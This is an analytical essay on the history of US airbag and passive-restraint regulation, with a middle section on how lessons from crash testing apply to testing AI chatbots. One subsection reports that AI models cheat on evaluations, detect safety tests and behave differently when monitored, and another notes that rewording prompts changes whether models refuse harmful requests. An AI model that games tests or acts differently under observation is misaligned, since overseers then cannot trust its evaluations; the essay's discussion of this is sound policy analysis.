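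Miller had a good point about timing, since full passive protection was not due until August 1975. But manufacturers needed much of that time to design and tool up, and they could not sensibly do either without knowing which designs would pass.

The court expressly left open whether the dummy was a good predictor of human injury, though a later opinion, *Pacific Legal Foundation v. Department of Transportation*, summarises the ruling as if it had found the dummies unlike human bodies. A dummy could give the same reading every time and still predict human injury poorly.

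### The new dummy and GM's production plans

NHTSA did not appeal, although Albaum thinks Miller's dissent could have supported an appeal. On 2 April 1973 the agency proposed the Hybrid II, a dummy that General Motors had developed with Alderson Research Laboratories, and it adopted the dummy on 1 August. NHTSA chose the Hybrid II partly because GM had already used it to test its own airbags. A company subject to the rule therefore supplied the dummy used to enforce it.

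The new specification went into a separate part of the Code of Federal Regulations (2020), which describes the dummies as "tools that measure the performance of occupant protection systems". NHTSA is still refining these tools, and in January 2025 it changed the specification of a dummy that represents a small woman (Federal Register, *Anthropomorphic Test Devices HIII 5th Percentile Female Test Dummy Incorporation by Reference*, 2025).

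While NHTSA was replacing the dummy, the passive-restraint requirement had no valid test. In a follow-up case, *Ford Motor Company v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (1973), the Sixth Circuit noted that its earlier ruling had indefinitely postponed every option except the interlock for cars built after mid-August 1973.

General Motors had planned to build 100,000 cars with airbags for the 1974 model year and a million for 1975. On 22 June 1973 its president, Ed Cole, told the transportation secretary that both plans were on hold because NHTSA had not settled the specification for the test dummy. He also asked the government to defer the 1976 requirement indefinitely. NHTSA then wrote the final specification to meet all of GM's objections. On 10 August Cole offered 50,000 cars with airbags for 1974 and 100,000 for 1975.

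The late specification reasonably explains the cut in 1974. It may also explain part of the much larger cut in 1975, because Cole said that automated tools for mass production would take at least 15 to 18 months. But in October, after the dummy was settled, GM still declined to prepare for mass production. It wanted to see how the cars it was already building performed in crashes, and it cited its engineers' estimates that belts could do as well as airbags. The ruling gave GM a good reason for a short delay, and GM used it to ask for a much longer one. NHTSA fixed the dummy in eight months, but the government did not issue another passive-restraint rule until 1977.

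Mashaw and Harfst, in *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference*, also argue that court defeats over its rules, together with judges' support for recalls, pushed NHTSA towards recalling defective cars. By the mid-1980s the agency had largely stopped writing rules. Mashaw and Harfst also blame Congress and the Reagan administration, so the dummy case was at most one cause among several.

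### What a chatbot test would have to specify

The objectivity requirement applies to federal vehicle standards, and legislators could write an AI behavioural standard without it. But an operator facing penalties would still want to know whether a regulator's test would give the same result as its own, and Peck's definition is a useful guide to what might go wrong with such tests.

Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so repeating a question may not produce an identical answer. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that when eight models were asked the same questions repeatedly, their answers were inconsistent 13% of the time on average, ranging from 5% for Claude Opus 5 to 21% for DeepSeek V4 Flash. But rewording the items in one questionnaire hardly changed the models' average scores. These questions were about opinions, so the figures may not apply to safety.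 Still, they suggest that a test can reliably measure how often a model gives a certain kind of answer, even when it cannot predict any single answer.

Wording can matter more when the request is dangerous. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025) presented 160 harmful requests from an existing safety test in 20 ways each, changing only the surrounding instructions or the formatting, and collected 35,200 responses from 11 models. For most models, the safety score varied by at least five percentage points between the best and worst wording, and for Mixtral 8x7B it varied by as much as 20. In one example about suicide, Llama 3 8B listed methods under one wording and refused under another. The researchers found significant differences in a median of 11 of the 45 pairs they compared, where chance alone would produce about two. The models were small by current standards,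 so the size of the effect may be out of date, but a change as small as a capital letter could still determine whether an operator passes such a test.

A person or a program also has to grade the answers. Stanovsky and colleagues used another AI model, GPT-4o-mini, and do not report how often it agreed with human raters. A regulator can fix the exact version and instructions of an automated grader, much as it can specify a measuring instrument, but the grades still depend on a judgement about what counts as harmful. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) used an automated monitor to count how often models cheated on its tests. Its staff revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms and checked it against cases that people had identified. They still treated the counts as lower bounds because the monitor might have missed some cheating.

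Some duties are easier to grade than others. In June 2026 AISI published RealityTest, which tests whether AI systems disclose what they are when users ask, in five languages and in both text and speech. People will rarely disagree about whether a chatbot admitted to being an AI, so even human raters might satisfy Peck's footnote. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users even when doing so is inaccurate or against their interests, is much harder to grade because raters have to decide whether praise was deserved, and reasonable people will differ on that.

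Long conversations are also difficult to test because a tester cannot script them in full. What the user writes next depends on the chatbot's last reply. People can play the user, but another AI model can do it faster, and that model then takes the place of the crash dummy. Two laboratories would have to use the same simulated user to get comparable results, and even a perfectly specified one might behave nothing like a distressed teenager in the third week of a conversation.

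A chatbot's test result can also go out of date quickly, because an operator can change the model or its hidden instructions overnight, whereas a car's structure stays much as the factory built it. A regulator could tie each result to a particular version and list the changes that require a new test. A long list would give operators a reason to put off changes, including safety fixes, but if the list leaves out too much, the result will soon describe a product that nobody uses.

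### How many conversations are enough

Suppose a model behaves properly in 99% of relevant conversations, and a rule requires it to get through 100 trials without a failure. The chance that it fails at least once is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

If two laboratories each run 100 independent trials, they will disagree on whether the model passes about 46% of the time, even if both follow the same procedure without error. Unlike the problem with the dummy's neck, this disagreement will remain however tightly each trial is specified.

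A 1% failure rate would be far too high for conversations about suicide. To show with 95% confidence that failures are rarer than 1 in 10,000, a laboratory needs enough clean trials that a model at that limit would get through them only 5% of the time:

0.9999ⁿ = 0.05, so n ≈ 30,000.

Even this test would often fail a good model. The table compares it with a larger test that allows a few failures.

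| True failure rate | Chance of passing 30,000 trials with no failures | Chance of passing 100,000 trials with at most four failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5,000 | 0.2% | less than 0.01% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5% | 3% |
| 1 in 20,000 | 22% | 44% |
| 1 in 50,000 | 55% | 95% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 74% | more than 99% |

A model ten times safer than the limit would fail the smaller test about a quarter of the time. It would almost always pass the larger test, while a model at the limit would almost always fail it. So a workable rule has to state a permitted failure rate, a sample size and the number of failures allowed. Legislators may find the permitted rate hard to defend, because on a service with ten million relevant conversations a year, a rate of 1 in 10,000 would allow 1,000 failures. But no finite number of trials can prove that a model complies with a law that permits no failures.

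Grader errors make rare failures harder to measure. At a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, a laboratory would expect three real failures in 30,000 trials. A grader that wrongly flags one proper answer in a thousand would add about 30 false ones, and somebody would have to separate these from the real failures. That would bring back the sort of official judgement that Peck objected to. But large samples are much more practical for chatbots than they were for airbags, because a laboratory can run thousands of short conversations automatically, while every crash test destroys a car.

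The trials also have to cover the conversations that matter, because thirty thousand repetitions of one question show only how a model answers that question. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that people find easy, arranged in families of four related prompts. The top five models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and related prompts. Four independent attempts at 97% would all succeed only about 89% of the time, so much of the drop comes from small error rates adding up. The researchers chose prompts on which a failure would be surprising, and the test measures ability rather than conduct. Even so, a regulator who saw only the single-try score would have a poor idea of how often a regular user encounters a failure.

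Kelly and colleagues released only about a fifth of their prompts. Withholding the rest is sensible, because developers could train a model on published prompts, but Peck wanted manufacturers to be able to duplicate the government's test. A regulator could publish its method for generating conversations and its full grading procedure, and keep the particular conversations secret. Operators could then use the method to generate their own conversations, and their results should agree with the regulator's within a margin that the regulator could state in advance.

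### Models that notice the test

The dummy ruling assumed that the thing under test would behave the same way outside the laboratory, which is becoming a less safe assumption for AI. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that AI systems are losing several properties that help monitors catch misbehaviour. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news summary of the work, AISI also found that models sometimes behave differently when they are monitored.

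OpenAI has reported that its newer models can often detect when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). The company also monitors models during training and internal use, and runs auditing agents that look for misbehaviour.

If a model behaves better whenever it suspects a test, running more trials does not solve the problem. Even 30,000 clean conversations would give a precise estimate of its behaviour in tests rather than in real use. Test conversations that closely resemble real ones should reduce the problem, and ordinary chat may be easier to imitate convincingly than a company's computer network. A regulator would still need some evidence from real use.

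### Whether crash tests generalise better

Stanovsky and colleagues think benchmarks cannot serve the purpose of crash tests. They argue that a car that withstands a crash at 100 km/h should withstand one at any lower speed, because engineers understand the physics. Nobody has a comparable theory of why a language model refuses one request and answers another, so a good score on the tested prompts does not guarantee how the model will respond to others.

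They are right that there is no such theory, but they overstate how good crash tests are. In 1971 Conrad Cooke, an analyst at NHTSA, questioned whether crashing cars into barriers could reproduce real accidents. Airbags are also an exception to the rule about speed, because a bag that inflates in a fairly minor crash can injure a child who is too close to it. GM's researchers were already studying that danger by 1972. The physics was well understood, but a test with an adult-sized dummy in the normal position would not reveal this danger.

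A better reply is that a regulator can estimate a failure rate without knowing its cause. If the tested conversations resemble real ones, the test results give a likely range for the real failure rate. The variation that Stanovsky and colleagues found is then a reason to test many wordings, and their experiment shows how to do it. This reply is weak when users deliberately search for wording that breaks a model, or when people start using the product in new ways. It is therefore a much stronger argument for a rule about how often a chatbot fails ordinary users than for a certificate that the chatbot is safe.

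Stanovsky and colleagues propose that regulators classify applications by risk. High-risk ones would need a human overseer and audits of their real outputs, while lower-risk ones would carry warnings and disclaimers. The warnings look weak, given how little buzzers and advertisements did to increase seat belt use. The audits are more promising, because they would catch failures that appear only in long conversations, after an update or when a model does not detect that it is being tested. But auditors would have to read samples of real conversations, some of them from people in distress who thought they were writing in private.

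## Airbags offered as an option, 1973 to 1977

Ordinary Americans could first order airbags in the 1974 model year, the same year the interlock was introduced. General Motors offered them on some of its large cars from 1974 to 1976, and about 10,000 people bought one. Carmakers took this as proof that the public did not want airbags, while supporters of airbags replied that GM had hardly tried to sell them. In December 1976 William Coleman, the transportation secretary, decided not to require airbags because he thought most Americans would not accept them, although he also thought they would save about 12,000 lives a year.

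### Two surveys

In May 1971, before anyone could buy an airbag, GM spent three days surveying 630 recent new-car buyers at a research facility near O'Hare airport in Chicago. Researchers interviewed them, showed them several kinds of restraint and played films of airbags and automatic belts in action. The buyers rated the choices before and after hearing GM's price estimates. Albaum reports that about half preferred airbags at nearly every stage.

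Chrysler published its own survey in May 1972. The company had shown 270 couples in Kansas City, Missouri, some cars with different restraints and a demonstration of an airbag. It had also given them a written statement of advantages and disadvantages, which listed many drawbacks for airbags and few for belts. This time 84% preferred belts and 3% preferred airbags.

Neither presentation was neutral. GM's films showed people an unfamiliar device working, whereas Chrysler's list gave them reasons to worry about it. The surveys also covered different kinds of car owner in different cities, so the framing may not explain the whole gap between 3% and about half, but it is hard to see what else could explain most of it.

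The 84% is also odd given how few people wore belts. Many of the people who told Chrysler they preferred belts probably did not use them, and may have preferred a cheap device they could ignore.

Chrysler published its survey results while it was challenging the passive-restraint rule in court. GM kept its own survey private. In 1975 GM told NHTSA that all the evidence, including Chrysler's survey, showed the public did not accept airbags. Representative John Burton of California publicised GM's findings in the late 1970s and accused the company of suppressing them.

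### Ten thousand cars

GM built 1,000 Chevrolets with airbags, which it called "air cushions", for trials, then offered them as an option on Cadillacs and some Buicks and Oldsmobiles. It expected to charge about $200, according to MotorBiscuit's *Vintage Car Safety News*. GM had cut its production plans during the dispute over the crash dummy but still intended to build 150,000 such cars for 1974 and 1975. It sold 10,243 over three model years.

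GM offered airbags only on large cars, and sales of large cars collapsed after the oil embargo began in October 1973. But that does not explain why so few of the people who still bought a large car chose an airbag. To find out, GM telephoned 475 buyers of full-size Oldsmobiles in 1975. Of these, 68% had been at least somewhat aware of the option, 11% had considered it and 3% had bought it.

So more than a quarter of those who considered an airbag bought one. That 3% is only about 14 people, and those who considered an airbag were probably already keen, so more publicity might not have sold airbags at the same rate. Still, GM lost most of its potential customers before they had considered the option.

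Price also mattered a lot. In the same survey, 57% thought airbags would be beneficial if every car had them. Only 1% expressed a great deal of interest in buying one at $300, compared with about a third at $100.

### Whether GM tried to sell them

A congressional subcommittee later asked GM what it had done to promote the option. GM replied that it had given every Cadillac, Buick and Oldsmobile dealer a ten-minute film to show customers, run a full-page newspaper advertisement in the twenty largest markets and in national news publications, and priced the airbag well below cost. It said it had no figures on how many airbag cars the dealers kept in stock (reproduced in Abeles, Burke and colleagues, 2004, *Analysis of Auto Industry and Consumer Response to Regulations and Technological Change*).

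GM told NHTSA in 1975 that it was losing $250 on each system. The low price is a point in the company's favour, but it also gave GM little reason to want more sales, unless higher volume would have brought the cost down quickly.

In November 1976, Albert Karr, a Wall Street Journal reporter, described the resistance he met when he tried to buy a car with airbags. His newspaper surveyed buyers and dealers and found that many dealers knew little about airbags, seldom mentioned them and often discouraged interested customers. Clarence Ditlow of the Center for Auto Safety told Congress that selling an option takes cars in the showroom, television advertising and a brochure. Ed Cole, who had been the airbag's most powerful supporter at GM before he retired as president, said the company had not tried to make customers want it. In 1979 his successor, E. M. Estes, admitted on television that GM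 "didn't really push" airbags.

NHTSA eventually paid the consultants Booz, Allen and Hamilton to investigate. Their report, *A Retrospective Analysis of the General Motors Air Cushion Restraint System Marketing* (1983), drew on company documents and interviews with dealers and consumers. The consultants found no lack of commitment at GM itself, despite what Estes had said. They blamed the dealers' lack of commitment and some consumer fears that GM's thin market research had missed. They also warned that the two-thirds of large-car owners who had expressed interest in airbags would not necessarily have bought them.

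This account is more careful than those either side gave at the time, but it is generous to GM, because a company that badly wants to sell a product can train its dealers. Abeles and colleagues describe GM doing this for the 1997 Cadillac Catera, with two half-day sessions on the car and its likely buyers.

### How the bags performed

By the spring of 1976, cars with airbags had travelled about 240 million miles. In a notice that June, the Department of Transportation (1976) counted 89 crashes in which the bags had inflated. In those crashes, four people had died and another 20 had suffered moderate or worse injuries. Emergency braking had thrown one of the dead, a six-week-old baby, into the dashboard before the crash. Two others died in crashes that destroyed the passenger compartment. The fourth, a driver, may already have been unconscious or dead when the car hit a tree. Airbags had also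 gone off six times without a collision, three of them in service garages.

These numbers were too small to show how well airbags worked. Charles Kahane, who analysed the deaths for NHTSA, would have expected fewer than four if airbags were as effective as the agency had estimated. Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found that injuries in frontal crashes were slightly milder with airbags than with lap and shoulder belts, but the difference was not statistically significant.

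The department's statement that airbags had caused no significant injuries to people sitting in the wrong position now looks premature. *Restraint Performance of the 1973-76 GM Air Cushion Restraint System* (1988) reviews the serious injuries in these cars, many of which happened in minor or moderate frontal crashes that left the passenger compartment intact. Tests with dummies and animals indicated that an inflating bag could cause such injuries to someone close to it. Few buyers in 1974 could have known this, but it was not simply irrational to be nervous about the bag itself.

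### Coleman's decision

Coleman, a corporate lawyer, became transportation secretary in 1975. James Gregory, who ran NHTSA, resigned in February 1976, and Coleman took over the decision about passive restraints. Before leaving, Gregory recommended requiring them for drivers from the 1980 model year and for front passengers two years later. He expected the public and Congress to object at first but thought the lives saved would justify the requirement.

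In his notice of June 1976, Coleman set out the arguments for a public hearing. He acknowledged that under a mandate, people who wore their belts would pay more for no measurable gain in protection, and so would subsidise people who did not. But he doubted that every car would have seat belts if their installation had depended on demand. He did not treat GM's sales as "conclusive evidence" of what the public wanted, because the economy, the move to smaller cars and the lack of advertising had affected them.

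One possible compromise was to make each manufacturer offer passive restraints as an option on at least one model in each size class. This would have preserved choice, but the Department of Transportation roughly estimated that an optional airbag would cost twice as much as a standard one, because factories would make fewer. Restraints of all kinds would prevent about 5,400 deaths a year if a quarter of cars had airbags, compared with 11,200 if every car had them and 3,000 with belts at their existing rate of use. Neither supporters nor opponents of a mandate liked this compromise.

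Coleman announced his decision on 6 December 1976, a month after President Ford lost the election. He accepted that airbags worked and said they could cost about $100 a car. But the 1974 law let Congress veto a mandate, and he feared the public would reject airbags as it had rejected the interlock. He thought a veto would cost the industry $600 million and seriously damage trust in safety regulation. He therefore proposed to put passive restraints in 500,000 cars over two years and let people see them work. Coleman mainly wanted to change the public's mind, whereas others had suggested a large trial to collect data.

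In *What Kind of Logic Did Coleman Follow?*, Nader replied that the interlock was a poor comparison because it required drivers to act before every trip, while an airbag does nothing until a crash. He also argued that the 1966 Act did not let a secretary reject an effective standard based on speculation about public opinion. If it did, carmakers could stop any rule by stirring up opposition.

Nader was right about the interlock. His legal argument was weaker, since a federal appeals court later held in *Pacific Legal Foundation v. Department of Transportation* that NHTSA had to consider public reaction. But Coleman had little good evidence of how the public would react. The carmakers' own trade association had polled licensed drivers in 1976 and found them less likely to vote against an airbag law than against a belt-use law. Coleman's fear of Congress was better founded, because it had voted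 against the interlock only two years earlier.

### The demonstration agreements

Coleman's staff negotiated through Christmas. On 18 January 1977, two days before the administration left office, the department announced these agreements.

| Company | What it agreed to | Model years | Price of the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ford | 140,000 cars with a driver's airbag | 1980 and 1981 | $50 |
| General Motors | Capacity for 300,000 cars with airbags, up to 50,000 of them for the driver only | 1980 and 1981 | $100, or $50 for the driver only |
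| Volkswagen | At least 125,000 cars with automatic belts | 1975 to 1980 | Its existing pricing |
| Mercedes-Benz | 2,250 cars with a driver's airbag | 1980 and 1981 | Up to $425 |

The airbag cars came to about 442,000 at most, and GM had promised only the capacity to build its share. Volkswagen's total included cars it had already sold. Even so, this would have been a much better test of demand than the 1974–76 test. GM was to spend $5 million to $15 million on promotion, and Ford $2 million. Several insurers offered 30% discounts on some types of cover.

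The manufacturers insisted on being able to withdraw if the department proposed another passive-restraint rule. This was reasonable, since they did not want to pay for a voluntary trial while preparing for a mandate. Coleman conceded, so the plan depended on an incoming administration that had made no commitments.

Brock Adams, President Carter's transportation secretary, said in February that he could not "rationalize" the demonstration. In late March he proposed a new rule, which allowed the companies to withdraw from the demonstration. When a reporter asked about it, he agreed that it was "now out the window". Adams argued that consumer resistance might not be a lawful reason for Coleman's decision, and that the interlock was a bad guide to how people would react to devices that required no action. He also thought the demonstration would delay a decision by five to eight years, while cars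 became smaller and their occupants needed more protection.

At a hearing in April, almost all the carmakers asked for a return to Coleman's plan. Adams instead issued a mandate later that year, which his successors repealed before it took effect. So the country entered the 1980s without the airbags or the evidence that the demonstration might have produced.

### Which preferences should count

"Consumer preference" had several meanings in this dispute. One was stated preference, which is what people tell a survey. In 1976 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety reported that about 80% of people planning to buy a new car preferred protection that required no action, and that they would pay $12 a month for it, though respondents didn't have to spend the money. Another was revealed preference, which is what people actually choose, and by that measure GM's airbag did very badly. But purchases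 only show what people prefer among the options they know about and can get, and the same is true of their choices among AI chatbots.

An informed preference is what someone would choose if they understood the risks and the alternatives. The department's June estimates imply that airbags in all 100 million cars would prevent about 8,200 more deaths a year than belts at existing rates of use. Over a car's ten-year life, the chance that its airbags would prevent a death was therefore

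8,200 ÷ 100,000,000 × 10 ≈ 1 in 1,200.

In June the department estimated that airbags would add $130 to the cost of a car, or about $160,000 for each death prevented, without counting injuries. That was less than the value NHTSA had put on a road death in 1972, so airbags were worth the money for the country as a whole. But a buyer in a showroom could easily dismiss a 1-in-1,200 chance that the car's airbags would prevent a death.

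Preferences can also depend on what people are used to. Coleman hoped that familiarity would make airbags popular, and the strong demand for them around 1990 suggests he was right.

The best argument for deferring to buyers is that they differ in ways a regulator cannot see. On the department's figures, someone who always wore a lap and shoulder belt would gain almost nothing from an airbag and might have better uses for the $130 that a mandate would make them spend. If enough people resent that, they may get the rule repealed, and then those who would have benefited lose the protection.

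But most drivers did not wear belts, so this cannot explain why most buyers turned airbags down. A buyer also chooses for passengers and the car's next owner. Nobody could buy a $100 airbag in 1974, because that price depended on mass production, which GM would not begin without more evidence that airbags worked. The 10,243 sales show that few people would seek out an unfamiliar option at about $200 from a dealer who might discourage them, but they are weak evidence of how people would have felt about a cheaper airbag that came with every car.

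## The rule repealed in 1981 and restored by the Supreme Court

Brock Adams, who had abandoned Coleman's demonstration, issued a new passive-restraint rule on 30 June 1977. The rule survived challenges in Congress and the courts, but carmakers found a cheap way to comply that might have saved few lives. The Reagan administration gave this as its main reason for repealing the rule in 1981. Two years later the Supreme Court held the repeal unlawful, in a decision that still limits how easily an American agency can drop a regulation.

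### Adams's rule in Congress and in court

The Department of Transportation's *Motor vehicle occupant crash protection* (1977) phased in the requirement by wheelbase, the distance between a car's front and rear axles. Carmakers would have to protect front-seat occupants passively in cars with wheelbases over 114 inches from September 1981, over 100 inches from September 1982, and in all cars from September 1983. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Background manual on the passive restraint issue* (1977) estimated that these phases would cover 2.5 million, 5 million and 2.5 million cars. Large cars came first because airbag designs for them already existed. Airbags have less time to inflate in small cars.

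Albaum reports that Joan Claybrook, the new head of NHTSA and a former colleague of Nader, had wanted the rule to take effect a year earlier. She later said that Adams's staff did not want it to take effect during his planned Senate campaign in 1980. Other senior NHTSA staff thought the manufacturers needed the extra time. Nader wanted passive restraints in every new car by September 1980, so he sued and called on Claybrook to resign.

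The 1974 law gave Congress 60 days to block the rule. Seven minutes after Adams's press conference ended, Representative E. G. Shuster of Pennsylvania introduced a measure to reject the rule. It attracted 162 co-sponsors, but a House committee narrowly voted to shelve it, and the Senate defeated a similar resolution by 65 votes to 31.

The Pacific Legal Foundation, which opposed the mandate, argued that Adams had too little evidence about airbags and had ignored public opinion. A federal appeals court rejected its case and Nader's in February 1979. But the judges agreed with the foundation that "the agency cannot fulfill its statutory responsibility unless it considers public reaction", since a device that people disable does not make them safer. They also doubted that a system as annoying as the interlock could count as "practicable". The court thought Adams had met the duty to consider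 public reaction by explaining how passive restraints differed from the interlock.

This made public acceptance partly a question of evidence, because officials had to ask whether people would leave a device working. It also gave later officials legal grounds for citing the risk of a backlash, as NHTSA did when it repealed the rule.

### Belts that people could unhook

In 1977 NHTSA expected carmakers to comply by putting airbags in 60% of new cars and automatic belts in the other 40%. By 1981 manufacturers planned to put automatic belts in about 99%. Most of these belts would be easy to detach and leave detached.

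In *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm*, the Supreme Court's opinion on the repeal, White (1983) traced how this had become possible. The automatic belt that NHTSA approved in 1971 did not detach. In April 1974 the agency accepted a carmaker's suggestion to add an ordinary latch for emergencies, as long as an interlock and a buzzer encouraged people to refasten the belt. After anger at the interlock led Congress to ban both devices later that year, NHTSA kept the latch without them, which weakened the automatic belt.

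Automatic belts were much cheaper than airbags, but not necessarily more popular. In 1979 General Motors asked 195 owners of its large cars in Chicago to choose between an airbag at $360 and several automatic belts at $80 to $150. Albaum reports that 70% chose the airbag. The following June, GM cancelled its airbag plans for 1982 models to save about $20 million in capital spending during a slump. It had also found in tests that an inflating bag could endanger a child sitting out of position, but by late 1979 it said it had this problem under control.

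Nader had warned in 1977 that the companies might try to meet the rule with belts. In 1980 Claybrook and Senator John Warner negotiated a compromise that would have delayed the rule but made the largest manufacturers offer airbags on at least one line of cars. The House defeated the compromise twice, the second time by three votes.

Nobody knew how many people would unhook the new belts. The best evidence came from two small cars already sold with detachable automatic belts.

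| Car | Number sold with automatic belts | Did it have an interlock? | Belt use with manual belts | Belt use with automatic belts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen Rabbit, 1975–80 | about 350,000 | Yes | 34% | 84% |
| Chevrolet Chevette, 1978–79 | 8,000 | Yes | 34% | 72% |
| Chevrolet Chevette, 1980 | 13,000 | No | 31% | 70% |

NHTSA argued that the interlocks had inflated these figures and that the buyers were unusual. The 1980 Chevette weakens the first argument, because belt use hardly changed when GM removed the interlock. But the buyers were clearly unusual, since about a third of them wore manual belts, compared with 10.9% of drivers in a 1979 survey of 19 cities.

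According to the appeals court that first reviewed the repeal, belt use had to rise by 13 percentage points for the rule to justify its cost. The gains in the table are 38 to 50 points. But if automatic belts instead multiplied the 10.9% by the same ratios as in these cars, the gain would be only 12 to 16 points. So the same surveys could suggest that the rule's benefits would far exceed its cost or roughly equal it.

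### The delay and the repeal

Sales of American-made cars fell from 8.3 million in 1979 to 6.2 million in 1981, and Chrysler had survived only with a federal loan guarantee. Ronald Reagan took office in January 1981 promising to cut regulation. David Stockman, who became his budget director, had already named the airbag rule as one to rescind quickly. Drew Lewis, the new transportation secretary, told car dealers that he would have liked a four-year moratorium and that "this administration opposes regulation".

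In February the Department of Transportation proposed delaying the first phase by a year. It conceded this would cause 600 more deaths and 4,300 more serious injuries. By April it had cut the estimate of deaths to between 75 and 490, partly because it now thought as few as 15% of people might use automatic belts. It expected keeping the original date would reduce the industry's profits by $292 million and eliminate 13,200 jobs. On 6 April the White House announced the delay and a proposal that could end the requirement. Both were part of a package of relief from 35 air-quality and safety rules.

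Insurers hired William Nordhaus, a Yale economist, who calculated that repeal would impose a net cost of about $4.5 billion. He assumed that 60% of people would use the automatic belts, while NHTSA estimated 15% to 60%. Henry Grabowski and Richard Arnould, who had no sponsor, found large benefits from automatic belts but essentially none from airbags, because airbags cost so much. Their work supported keeping the rule but not requiring airbags.

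Raymond Peck, Reagan's choice to run NHTSA, wrote the first draft of the decision himself while on vacation in Colorado. Three senior officials later told Albaum that they had made their disagreement clear. Peck told Congress that the staff all thought the belts would not work but feared that without the rule nobody would get airbags. He believed he could persuade companies to offer airbags voluntarily, and he helped arrange a government order for 5,000 Fords with driver's airbags.

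NHTSA announced the repeal on 23 October 1981. It reasoned that nearly all cars would have detachable automatic belts, and that once someone unhooked one, using it again would take the same deliberate action as using a manual belt. The agency said it could not reliably predict even a five-percentage-point rise in belt use, and it did not think such an uncertain benefit justified making buyers pay about $1 billion a year. It also feared "poisoning" public opinion against later safety measures.

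If the belts would have gone unused, this was a sensible reason not to require them. But GM and Chrysler, which were arguing that detachable belts would make the rule ineffective, had themselves chosen those belts as their way to comply. Claybrook, by then out of office, complained that the government was letting the companies decide the issue by offering a system the public would dislike.

### What the Supreme Court decided

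The same appeals court that had upheld Adams's rule overturned the repeal in June 1982. It thought Congress had repeatedly supported passive restraints, so NHTSA needed especially convincing reasons to abandon them. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that argument on 24 June 1983 but still ruled against the agency. Justice Byron White, who wrote the opinion, noted that Congress had opposed passive restraints just as strongly in other votes.

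The carmakers' trade association wanted the Court to review the repeal very lightly, as judges do when an agency decides not to regulate in the first place. White refused because the 1966 Act provided for review of orders "revoking" a standard as well as those establishing one, and because an agency that repeals a rule is reversing its own earlier judgement. The Court therefore asked whether the repeal was "arbitrary and capricious", the usual test for a new regulation.

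Under this test, an agency must examine the relevant data and explain how the facts led to its choice. It fails if it relies on factors Congress did not intend it to consider, ignores an important part of the problem, or gives an explanation that is implausible or contradicts the evidence. Judges may not substitute their own policy for the agency's or supply reasons the agency did not give.

All nine justices agreed that NHTSA had failed the test on airbags. Its objection applied only to detachable belts, and it had reaffirmed in the same proceeding that airbags worked. It could have stopped accepting those belts and required airbags, but its explanation never discussed that option. White wrote that the industry had waged "the regulatory equivalent of war" against the airbag and lost, and that the industry's choice of an ineffective belt was no reason to revoke the standard. In court, lawyers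 for the government and the carmakers raised the difficulty of fitting airbags in small cars and the likely public reaction. The Court would not consider these reasons because NHTSA had not relied on them.

White added that an agency does not have to discuss every conceivable alternative, but airbags were already one of the two main ways to comply with the rule, so the agency had to consider requiring them. This requirement matters for any performance standard, because without it companies could choose the worst device that passes the test and then cite its failings as grounds for repeal.

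Only five justices thought NHTSA had also dismissed detachable belts too quickly. They accepted that the agency could discount the surveys of Rabbits and Chevettes, but objected that it had ignored inertia. An occupant has to fasten a manual belt on every trip, while an automatic belt keeps working until somebody detaches it, and works again on later trips once somebody reconnects it.

A simple example shows how much this could matter. Suppose a driver fastens a manual belt on 30% of trips. With an automatic belt, suppose the same driver has a 30% chance of reconnecting it before any trip when it is detached, and a 10% chance of detaching it when it is connected. In the long run, the belt will be connected on

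0.30 ÷ (0.30 + 0.10) = 75% of trips.

A driver who detaches an automatic belt on the first day and never reconnects it gets no benefit, and inertia then keeps the belt unused. NHTSA's surveys suggested that 20% to 40% of people opposed wearing manual belts, while most of the others forgot or found them a nuisance. The agency did not discuss these findings when it explained the repeal.

NHTSA had also considered automatic belts that do not detach but let out slack so that the wearer can escape. It rejected them along with the interlock because they compel use and might provoke the public. White saw no basis for equating the two, because a nondetachable belt does not prevent anyone from driving. NHTSA had approved such a belt for GM in 1978 and found that wearers could escape from it safely.

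Justice William Rehnquist wrote for the other four. They agreed that NHTSA should have explained why it gave up on airbags and on belts that do not detach, but they thought its explanation about detachable belts was adequate. Rehnquist said the change of policy seemed related to the election of a new president, which he called "a perfectly reasonable basis" for an agency to reappraise costs and benefits, as long as it stays within the law.

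White also accepted that an agency's view of the public interest can change without any change in circumstances. The justices mainly disagreed about how much explanation an agency must give when the evidence is limited. Rehnquist's position on detachable belts was reasonable, since the likely gain in belt use could have been above or below the break-even point. But NHTSA had given no reasoning on airbags for the justices to defer to.

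The Court sent the matter back to NHTSA rather than ordering airbags, and the agency could have repealed the rule again with better reasons. The Department of Transportation suspended the requirement for a year while it considered the decision, and Elizabeth Dole, the new secretary, adopted a different rule in 1984. According to a Justice Department brief, its phase-in began in September 1986, five years after the date Adams had set.

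The insurers' lawsuit could not recover the time lost to the repeal. The appeals court noted that carmakers had begun to dismantle their passive-restraint programmes within hours of the repeal. A year later, NHTSA reported that the companies could not comply before September 1985. An industry can get much of what it wants from even an unlawful repeal if it stops preparing to comply while the case goes on.

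### Why insurers sued

Nader's organisations and the Center for Auto Safety had often gone to court over car safety, but State Farm, a large car insurer, led this case. Among insurers, Allstate had been the main advocate for airbags, while State Farm usually led on bumpers. Albaum reports that Allstate's chairman did not want to lead an attack on the Reagan administration. State Farm's general counsel, Don McHugh, then persuaded the company's chief executive to sue, citing the public-health benefits and the savings to the company. An insurers' trade association joined the case.

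Car insurers pay for many of the injuries that airbags and belts prevent. In the 1970s, inflation raised the cost of claims while regulators froze some premiums. An insurer that cannot raise its prices has a strong reason to reduce injuries. In the long run, competition should lead insurers to pass some of the savings on to drivers.

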